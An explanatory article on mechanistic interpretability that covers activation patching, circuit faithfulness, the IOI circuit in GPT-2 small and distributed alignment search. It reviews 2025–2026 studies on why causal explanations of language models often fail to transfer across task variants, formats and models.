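# Why causal explanations of neural networks often fail to carry over between tasks, and why they are hard to scale to large models

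## What is a causal mapping of a neural network, and how is it tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Anyone who has a network's weights can list every multiplication that leads to an answer, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that such a list gives no understanding of the principles behind the behaviour. Researchers therefore look for a shorter account, in which particular parts of the network carry out recognisable steps, such as finding the name that occurs twice in a sentence. To test the account, they intervene by changing one part while the network runs, then check whether the output changes as the account predicts. A *causal mapping* is a claim, tested by intervention, that a given part of a network carries out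 a given step of a computation.

Researchers produce causal mappings with two families of methods. In circuit discovery, they search the network for the few parts on which a behaviour depends. In causal abstraction, they first propose an algorithm the network might implement, then look for where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between token positions, and it "attends to" a token when it gives that token's position a large weight. An MLP block transforms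 the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks are the *components* of the model.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these components communicate. Each component reads its input from a running vector, called the *residual stream*, and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the stream is just the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. (A normalisation step rescales the vector before each component reads it, but most accounts omit this for simplicity.) After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, which are raw scores for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

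Every component's input is a sum, so researchers can examine each term separately. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), if a component computes f(a + b), where a and b are the outputs of two earlier components, the graph of the computation has an edge from a to f and another from b to f. An *edge* is the direct path by which one component's output reaches a later component, however many layers lie between them. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is one of the models that interpretability researchers have studied most. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. With the token vectors as a starting node and the logits as an end node, its graph has about 11,600 edges. An attention head uses its input in three ways (as query, key and value), and counting these separately raises the number to about 32,500.

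### Activation patching

The most common intervention is *activation patching*, in which researchers replace an internal activation with the value it takes on another prompt and measure the change in output. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose it because it has a clear linguistic meaning and a simple solution, which is to give the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

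Patching also needs a *counterfactual prompt*, a copy of the original prompt changed just enough to make a different answer correct. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make one by replacing the second "John" with "Mary". The new prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", should be completed with "John". It is still an ordinary IOI sentence, and it has the same number of tokens as the original, so each position in one prompt corresponds to a position in the other.

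1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run the model on the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen component with its saved value. All later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
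4. Compare the new logit difference with the old one, then repeat for the next component.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the counterfactual. If patching one head brings it down to 0, the patch has moved the output halfway to its counterfactual value, and the head scores (3 − 0) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5. Patching a head that doesn't affect the choice of name leaves the difference at 3, so that head scores 0. Researchers usually average these scores over hundreds of prompts.

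The copying can also go the other way, from the original prompt into the counterfactual, and the two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with two components, either of which is enough to produce the right output. Corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who only corrupts single components will miss both. Restoring either one in an otherwise corrupted run brings back the right output and so reveals that component's role. When the output needs both components, corrupting either one reveals its role, but restoring only one does not. To test a single edge, researchers use path patching, which replaces the value sent to one chosen later component while the rest of the model continues to receive the original.

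Patching results depend on what the two prompts have in common. In the example above, both prompts contain the same two names in the same opening clause, so the experiment can only detect components that respond to which name is repeated. A head that registers that the answer must be a person's name would do the same thing on both prompts, so patching it would have no effect. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For instance, if the counterfactual replaces one name with a random third name, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a patching result supports no claim about prompts outside the set the researcher tested.

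### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Patching one component at a time shows which parts matter. To find out whether a group of parts is enough by itself, researchers remove everything else, a procedure called *ablation*. It comes in three main kinds:

- Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, because later components may rely on the output having its usual average size. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results.
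- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant.
- Resample or counterfactual ablation substitutes the component's output on another prompt, as in activation patching. Each component then has a value that the model really produces on some input.

The choice of reference set matters a good deal in mean ablation. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form as the IOI prompts, but with three unrelated names. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averages over those prompts would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, and the "removed" components would still have helped with the task.

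A *circuit* is a small subgraph of components and edges that, according to its discoverers, produces a given behaviour. The usual measure of its quality is *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the common formula

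faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model, and ∅ the empty circuit, in which the experimenter has ablated everything. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit −1 and the circuit 3.5, then faithfulness is (3.5 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.9. The empty circuit has a negative value in this example because counterfactual ablation fills the model with activations from a prompt whose right answer is the other name.

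Faithfulness is described as a share, but it can be below 0 or above 1. Some components push the model towards the wrong answer, so a circuit that omits them can outperform the whole model. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.5 would score 5.5 / 5 = 1.1. A score above 1 does not indicate an especially good explanation, because the circuit then behaves differently from the model it is supposed to explain. A circuit can also score below 0 if it keeps components that favour the wrong name and omits those that normally outweigh them. With a logit difference of −1.5, it would do worse than the empty circuit and score −0.5 / 5 = −0.1.

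A circuit's faithfulness must also be judged against its size, because the complete graph always has a faithfulness of 1 but explains nothing. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compare methods by the whole curve of faithfulness against size.

Early researchers found circuits largely by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the graph one connection at a time. It replaces the activations on each connection and cuts the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Attribution patching is a faster substitute that uses gradients to estimate the effects of many separate patches at once.

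### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit, which performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. It consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes and makes up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. They worked backwards with path patching, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly and then for heads that affect those heads.

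The circuit begins at the second "John". *Duplicate token heads* attend from there to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. *Induction heads* produce the same signal using information about the first "John" that *previous token heads* have already copied to the token after it. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) then carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where the model must produce the next word. Their output makes the three *name mover heads* attend less to "John". The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is now "Mary".

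Two further classes of heads fit this account less well. Two *negative name mover heads* push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they do so because hedging reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. Eight *backup name mover heads* do little copying until the experimenter knocks out the regular name movers, then take over. Knocking out all three regular name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

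The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit fell short of it by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the performance. Wang and colleagues did not subtract the score of an empty circuit, so their 87% is not directly comparable with figures from the formula above. They also tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether performance fell equally in both. The two scores stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the scores up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the negative and backup heads, was more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1, but was easier to prove incomplete, so a circuit can be highly faithful and still omit a substantial part of the mechanism.

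The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues kept all of them running throughout, and when they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Circuit discovery first finds a part of the network and then interprets it. Causal abstraction works in the opposite order, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm for the task, then searches the network's activations for each of the algorithm's variables. The search produces an *alignment map*, which matches each variable to the part of the activations that stands for it.

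Researchers test a causal mapping with an *interchange intervention*, which gives a variable, or the activations aligned with it, the value it would have on a second input. *MIB* has an example from addition. Suppose the algorithm adds two numbers digit by digit, with a variable for the carry. The base input, 17 + 25, has a carry of 1, and the second input, called the source, is 30 + 47, which has a carry of 0. If the researcher runs the algorithm on 17 + 25 but sets the carry to its value from 30 + 47, the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42. If the network also computes a carry, and the alignment map has located it, then copying the aligned activations from the source run into the base run should make the network answer 32 too.

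This changes the network in the same way as activation patching. But a patching experiment measures how far the output moves, whereas here the algorithm specifies in advance which output should appear, even when that output is wrong for both inputs.

*Causal abstraction* is the relation that holds when interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network have matching effects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state it as an equation:

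τ(L[I ← i](x)) = H[τ(I ← i)](τ(x))

Here L is the network (the low-level model), H is the algorithm (the high-level model), x is an input, I ← i is an intervention that sets some activations I to the values i, and τ translates network values into values of the algorithm. For every input and every intervention, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Real networks seldom meet this strict requirement, so in practice researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For the carry variable, the best layer that Mueller and colleagues found in Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, reached a modest 65% with the alignment method described next.

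### Distributed alignment search

Early work on causal abstraction looked for variables in particular neurons, meaning single coordinates of an activation vector. There is little reason to expect them there. As Elhage and colleagues observed, one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so its individual coordinates have no special status. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, lets a variable occupy any linear subspace of the activations, that is, any set of directions, whether or not they coincide with neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. For a single variable the new activation vector is

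h_new = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source)

The matrix R rotates the activation vectors of the base and source inputs. P₁ keeps the source's values for the rotated coordinates that stand for the variable, and P₀ keeps the base's values for the rest. R⁻¹ rotates the combined vector back, and the network continues its run from there. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust R so that the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher must choose the layer and the number of coordinates, though a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) learns the number of coordinates.

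Geiger, Wu and colleagues explain the need for rotation with a tiny network that computes logical AND. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The candidate algorithm stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another, then combines them. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), setting the algorithm's first variable to its source value makes both variables 1, so the right answer after the swap is "true".

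If h₁ stood for the first variable, swapping h₁ should have the same effect. The base has hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94) and the source has (0.60, 1.28), so the swap gives (0.60, 0.94). The output is −0.26, which means "false". Rotating both hidden vectors by −20° before the swap undoes the rotation in the network's weights and turns the vectors into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output is 0.08, which means "true". The network does represent the two inputs separately, but not in separate hidden units.

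Over all 16 pairs of base and source, the plain swap agrees with the algorithm 15 times (an IIA of 0.94) and the rotated swap agrees 16 times (an IIA of 1). The gap is more significant than it looks, because a network that always answered "false" would score 0.75. The algorithm outputs "true" for only four of the 16 pairs. An IIA value therefore needs to be compared with a baseline of this kind.

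In a larger test, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 for an algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. In a second experiment, on whether one sentence entails another, DAS also reached a perfect IIA for a variable that records whether one word entails another. But the subspace aligned with that variable could be split almost perfectly into two parts, each recording only the identity of one word. So even a perfect IIA can leave open exactly what the network represents.

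A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network trained to represent activations using a few active features from a very large set. Unlike DAS, it doesn't need an algorithm to guide it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that its features are correlational at first. They become part of a causal mapping only once an intervention has linked them to the model's behaviour.

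### What it can mean for a mapping to generalise

Faithfulness and IIA are averages over a particular set of inputs, measured in one model with one intervention method. A mapping may generalise when the researcher changes one of these but not when they change another.

The mildest change is to use other prompts for the same task. A mapping *transfers* if it was found on one set of prompts and is also faithful on another. Wang and colleagues found an early reason to doubt that mappings transfer when they added a sentence to the prompts so that "Mary" was repeated as well as "John". GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual prompts. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern the original analysis had not covered.

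To test a mapping on *other tasks*, a researcher may check whether the same components reappear, and whether ablating one task's circuit harms that task more than others, which is called *specificity*. The two checks can give different results. A shared component also need not have the same role in each task. Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated sequences, but in the IOI circuit they supply a signal about position.

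*Other measurements* keep the model and task fixed but change the ablation, the counterfactual prompt or the metric. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI prompts with random noise instead of swapping the name, patching identified a different set of attention heads.

Finally, we can ask whether an explanation carries over to *other models*. Head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small has no natural counterpart in a model with more layers and different weights, so the algorithm or the types of head might carry over, but not the list of components. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found mixed results. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly affected the logits, but some of them did not attend to either name.

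## Does a circuit found on one version of a task explain the model on another version?

Researchers can phrase the same task in many ways. An indirect object identification (IOI) prompt can name three people instead of two, mention the subject first, or refer to people by letters. If a circuit describes how a model performs IOI in general, it should stay faithful under all these changes.

Some changes to the prompts make little difference to which components circuit discovery finds. On IOI prompts that mention the indirect object two or three times, circuit discovery in GPT-2 small still selects the same heads as in the original circuit, and the edges overlap by 92% and 85% respectively. But overlap doesn't measure how well one circuit would perform in place of the other, which researchers have to test by running the circuit from one variant on the prompts of another.

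### Circuits tested on other variants of their task

Rai and colleagues did this for 136 pairs of variants from four tasks, including IOI. In the entity binding task, the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". In the addition task, it completes sums such as "10 + 50 =". In the sequence completion task, it continues a list of names that has already appeared in the same order.

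The study used 32 task variants: seven for IOI, 17 for entity binding, five for addition and three for sequence completion. The two variants in a pair differ in only one respect, which may be complexity (such as the number of people or boxes), syntax (such as word order, or which box the question is about) or domain (such as letters in place of names). The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. GPT-2 small can't do entity binding or addition reliably, so the study tested it only on IOI and sequence completion. Llama was the only model tested on addition.

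For each variant, Rai and colleagues discovered a circuit on 600 prompts with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that scores edges, and kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from its own variant and on 200 from the other variant in the pair. The shortfall of variant i's circuit on variant j is

Δ(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

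where f is faithfulness, Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the two circuits, and Dⱼ is the set of test prompts for variant j. Both terms use the same prompts, so a variant on which all circuits score badly does not create a shortfall by itself.

Faithfulness also varies with the choice of test prompts. To allow for this, the researchers drew two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 test prompts and compared the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the variant's noise floor at the 95th percentile of the gaps between the two scores. A transfer counts as failed only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The floors ranged from 0.013 on addition to 0.219 on entity binding, with a median of 0.056.

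| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions, but counting each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeed. Sequence-completion circuits are interchangeable in all three models, while only three of the 21 IOI pairs transfer both ways. Entity binding supplies 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

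The largest loss of faithfulness that Rai and colleagues discuss is in an entity-binding task. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, from "The fan is in box E" to "the egg is in box V". The list stays the same, but the question is always about the first box in one variant and always about the eighth in another. On questions about the eighth box, Qwen's eighth-position circuit has a faithfulness of 0.93, but the first-position circuit reaches only 0.27, a shortfall of 0.66. (The main text gives 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80 for that score.) The eighth-position circuit scores 1.22 on questions about the first box, so this pair counts as transferring one way.

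The score drops sharply at the last box instead of declining gradually with distance. The first-position circuit scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about the second to the seventh box, but only 0.27 on the eighth. Circuits from most other positions also do badly on the eighth box, and only the seventh-position circuit does well, with 0.82. The model therefore seems to use parts for the last item that it hardly uses for the others. Studies in causal abstraction have also found more than one mechanism for entity binding.

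Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task. The table below lists these pairs, with the score of the variant's own circuit in brackets.

| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Third and eighth box | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Qwen | Fourth and eighth box | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |
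| Llama | First and eighth box | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |
| Llama | IOI with three people, IOI with an added sentence | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| GPT-2 small | IOI with names, IOI with letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
| Llama | IOI with names, IOI with letters | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Qwen | IOI with names, IOI with letters | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |

A circuit may fail to transfer for three reasons. The model may compute the answer differently on the two variants, in which case the researcher needs two explanations. The circuit may be fitted to its prompts and omit parts of the mechanism that those prompts didn't require, in which case the researcher needs a more complete explanation. Or the measurement may be too noisy to tell two equally good circuits apart, in which case the researcher needs more data.

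### How many failures could be noise?

Some of the failures are very small. On addition, no shortfall exceeds about 0.03, but two of the five pairs still count as one-way failures because the task's noise floors are so low. All the addition circuits are interchangeable for practical purposes, and each scores at least 0.90 on every variant Rai and colleagues tested it on.

The counting rule also treats a higher score as better, although a score above 1 means the circuit departs from the model's behaviour. In the first row of the table, the eighth-position circuit scores 0.96 on questions about the third box. This counts as a failure because the third-position circuit scores 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model. A Qwen circuit from lists of eight boxes scores 1.98 on lists of two, yet this counts as a successful transfer. Both borrowed circuits score below 0.80 in only four of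 the seven pairs, and three of those four involve the change from names to letters.

The floors include noise from the choice of test prompts but not from the choice of discovery prompts, which also changes the circuit somewhat. When Rai and colleagues discovered circuits on two separate halves of the same variant's prompts, the overlap between them (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) was 0.58. Circuits from different variants had a median overlap of 0.54 if the pair transferred both ways, 0.55 if it transferred one way and 0.45 if it transferred neither way. Two random sets of edges of this size would have an overlap of 0.026. Circuits from different variants therefore share far more edges than expected by chance, and much of the difference between them also appears between two samples of the same variant. Half a set of prompts gives a noisier circuit than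 a whole set, so this comparison probably overstates the noise, but it still suggests that low edge overlap is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measured how much a circuit varies between samples of prompts from the same task, in which the model judges whether a statement about sport is plausible. Sun divided the prompts at random into five groups, ranked the model's edges by importance in each group, and compared the rankings. For both Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, the rankings were significantly more similar when the model reasoned step by step before answering. The groups differed only by chance, so the variation between samples depends partly on how the researcher prompts the model.

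The largest failures are too large to be test-set noise. The shortfall of 0.66 on the eighth box is three times the highest floor in the study. The failure between names and letters is smaller, but it occurs in all three models. In GPT-2 small, it also occurs with a method that cuts each edge directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients. With that method, the names circuit scores 0.62 on letters, compared with 0.90 for the letters circuit. The letters circuit scores 0.65 on names, compared with 0.94 for the names circuit.

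### When the model computes the answer differently

Faithfulness scores alone can't establish that a model uses different computations for two variants of a task. That requires looking at what the model's components pass to each other on individual prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* with ACC++, a method that traces a separate circuit for each prompt and needs no counterfactual prompt.

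ACC++ explains why an attention head attends from one token to another. The head computes its attention score by multiplying the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens with a fixed matrix. ACC++ splits the matrix into separate directions, and splits each vector into the outputs of earlier components. Every combination of an earlier component and a direction is a candidate *signal*. The algorithm ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them one by one, starting from the top, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the algorithm repeats the procedure for the earlier heads.

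Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for prompts that mention the indirect object first ("Mary and John ... John gave") and one for prompts that mention the subject first ("John and Mary ... John gave"). Wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the circuits instead formed many smaller clusters based on wording. Which prompt changes affect the circuit therefore depends on the model, and a researcher can't know in advance which variants to test.

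In GPT-2 small, the difference is clearest in head 9 of layer 9, one of the name mover heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. It moves the indirect object to the output in both clusters, but different signals direct its attention to that name. When the subject comes first, four heads mark the indirect object with a feature that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same feature at the final word "to", and this match makes the name mover attend to the indirect object. When the indirect object comes first, it isn't the second item, and the name mover depends on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure.

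The labels are tentative because a language model wrote them from examples of text that activate each signal, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their labels fit. But the difference in the head's input does not depend on the labels. The signals it receives in the two clusters have a negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions.

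Rai and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With direct ablation of edges in GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts that mention the indirect object first scores only 0.54 on prompts with the other order, where that order's own circuit scores 0.94. The reverse transfer succeeds, with the transferred circuit scoring 0.93 and the order's own circuit 0.87. But a list of edges doesn't show which signals they carry. A circuit that keeps an edge keeps everything that passes along it, so one set of edges can be faithful on both orders while carrying different signals on each. More detailed descriptions of a mechanism therefore seem to carry over less well. The heads are often the same, the edges less often, and the signals may differ even where the heads and edges agree.

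A multilingual version of IOI shows the same pattern. Franco and colleagues traced the circuits that mGPT, a multilingual model, used for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same components in all four languages. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, because some signals were specific to one language. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two distances, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

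Differences in a model's accuracy can also indicate that its computations differ. Sun had Gemma-2 2B add two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks, one for each combination of lengths. He scored every edge by how much ablating it changed performance, then compared the subtasks by the rank correlation of their scores. At a correlation threshold of 0.4, all 64 fell into one group, so the subtasks share a core computation. At 0.6 they split into about five families, with sums whose first number was longer in a different family from sums whose second number was longer. A model that had learned that a + b equals b + a could use the same computation for both orders. Gemma's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

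Sun compared rankings and did not test whether one subtask's circuit was faithful on another, so his families are only indirect evidence about transfer. He also shows that a change of circuit can be appropriate. In expressions that contain only "not", "true" and "false", brackets never change the answer, but phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, used a significantly different circuit when they were present, and its accuracy fell by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", brackets could change the answer, and the model again used different circuits with and without them, but without a similar drop in accuracy.

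De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that circuits and abilities carry over together, in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they defined the circuit as the 1% of MLP units with the highest attribution scores. They calculated these scores from the model's own answers, so the method also works in formats where most answers are wrong.

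| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits ("44 + 22 =") | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The models were most accurate on the formats whose circuits overlapped most with the circuit for digits. Models with a larger overlap were also more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), while the correlation in Italian (0.47) was not statistically significant. On individual problems, the model almost always gave a wrong answer when the problem hardly engaged the circuit for digits, and a right answer was more likely, though far from certain, when it did. De Varda and colleagues patched the units directly and confirmed that this was not an artefact of the gradient estimates. In Llama-3.1 8B, however, the model's uncertainty over its next token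 explained about as much of the variation in correct answers as the circuit did in English, and considerably more in Spanish and Italian.

Rai and colleagues found that circuits for symbolic and verbal addition are interchangeable in Llama, which seems to conflict with these results. But their verbal prompts keep the digits, as in "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", and Llama answers nearly all of them correctly. De Varda and colleagues wrote the numbers as words, which the models handle much worse. The comparison is loose because one study counts edges and the other MLP units, but both fit the view that a circuit carries over where the ability does. Where neither carries over, the circuit may describe the computation correctly but be named after a task that is broader than what the model can do.

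### When the circuit is fitted to its prompts

One-way transfer is by far the most common outcome in Rai and colleagues' experiment, and an incomplete circuit is often the simplest explanation. In Llama, the circuit found on IOI prompts with two people has a faithfulness score of 0.57 on prompts with three people, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit. The three-person circuit also scores 0.98 on two-person prompts, higher than the two-person circuit's 0.90. The three-person prompts apparently require all the edges that the two-person prompts do, plus some extra ones. Discovery on the two-person prompts gives those extra edges low scores and drops them. Rai and colleagues note that one-way transfer could also come from two distinct mechanisms that partly overlap, and faithfulness scores can't show which explanation is correct.

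Fitting is easier to recognise when the circuit comes from very uniform prompts. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for "error circuits", sets of MLP units whose suppression corrects a model's mistakes. These differ from the circuits above, which researchers keep while ablating everything else. The study uses grade-school word problems that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1 8B tend to get wrong, grouped into five error patterns per model. The problems in a group have the same reasoning structure but different names and numbers. An optimisation procedure learns which units to switch off to correct the wrong answers while preserving the right ones. Each circuit contains less than 1% of the candidate units.

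Liu and colleagues then rephrased the problems, kept the reasoning structure, and switched off the same units without searching again. Accuracy rose in all ten cases, so the circuits had captured more than the wording of the original problems. But the gains were smaller, especially in Qwen.

| Model | Original wording, before and after | Rephrased, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2% → 89% | 10% → 25% |
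| Llama-3.1 8B | 20% → 94% | 29% → 75% |

The figures are averages over the five error patterns. On the original wording, sets of the same size that started from randomly chosen units and went through the same optimisation repaired far less, with average accuracies of at most 13.5%, so the search had found units that matter to the errors. In Llama, most of the effect remains after the rephrasing, but in Qwen most of it depends on the form of the prompts used in the search.

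The obvious remedy for a circuit fitted to narrow prompts is to discover it on more varied ones. This does raise faithfulness across variants, but the result may be several mechanisms in one circuit. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing whole tasks. They discovered one circuit on addition prompts, one on entity-binding prompts, and one on an equal mixture of the two, again keeping 5% of the edges each time. In Llama the results were:

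| Circuit discovered on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit works poorly on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. The mixed circuit is largely a union of the other two. Of its edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. Llama has about a million edges in this analysis, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 50,000 edges, which leaves room for both.

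The same thing happened with EAP-IG in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, while the circuit found on an equal mixture of prompts from both tasks scored 0.63 on each. Even with only 30% IOI prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the dedicated circuit's faithfulness on IOI. With EAP, an earlier and cruder gradient method, two of nine mixtures did not show the effect. One of those two circuits in effect captured only addition, scoring 0.71 on it and 0.08 on entity binding.

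This happens because most circuit discovery methods score each edge on each prompt, average the scores over all prompts, and keep the edges with the highest averages. Suppose half the prompts depend on edge A, which scores 0.8 on them and 0 on the rest, and the other half depend on edge B in the same way. Both edges average 0.4. An edge that scores 0.4 on every prompt has the same average, so the ranking can't distinguish specialised edges from general ones, and the circuit includes both kinds. Measuring faithfulness doesn't reveal this mixture, because the circuit contains the edges each prompt depends on. An edge that scores 0.8 on only a tenth of the prompts averages 0.08 and will probably drop out, even though those prompts depend on it.

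High faithfulness on a varied set of prompts is therefore compatible with one mechanism or with several. Rai and colleagues propose to separate the prompts before averaging, which they call *data-driven circuit discovery*. Their version of it has four steps:

1. Calculate the score of every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only which edges these are.
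3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

When the method was applied to mixtures of whole tasks, it never put two tasks in the same group in any of the three models. Each resulting circuit was faithful on its own task, but its faithfulness on the others was close to zero. When Rai and colleagues divided the same prompts at random, every group contained a mixture of tasks, and its circuit was faithful on all of them.

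The method is less reliable within a single task. Its rule for choosing the number of groups typically produced ten where there were two or three variants, so the researchers supplied the true number. The grouping then separated the variants well for the seven pairs whose circuits transfer in neither direction. It placed all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The faithfulness of the groups' circuits showed a clear boundary between the variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, whose circuits transfer in at least one direction, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

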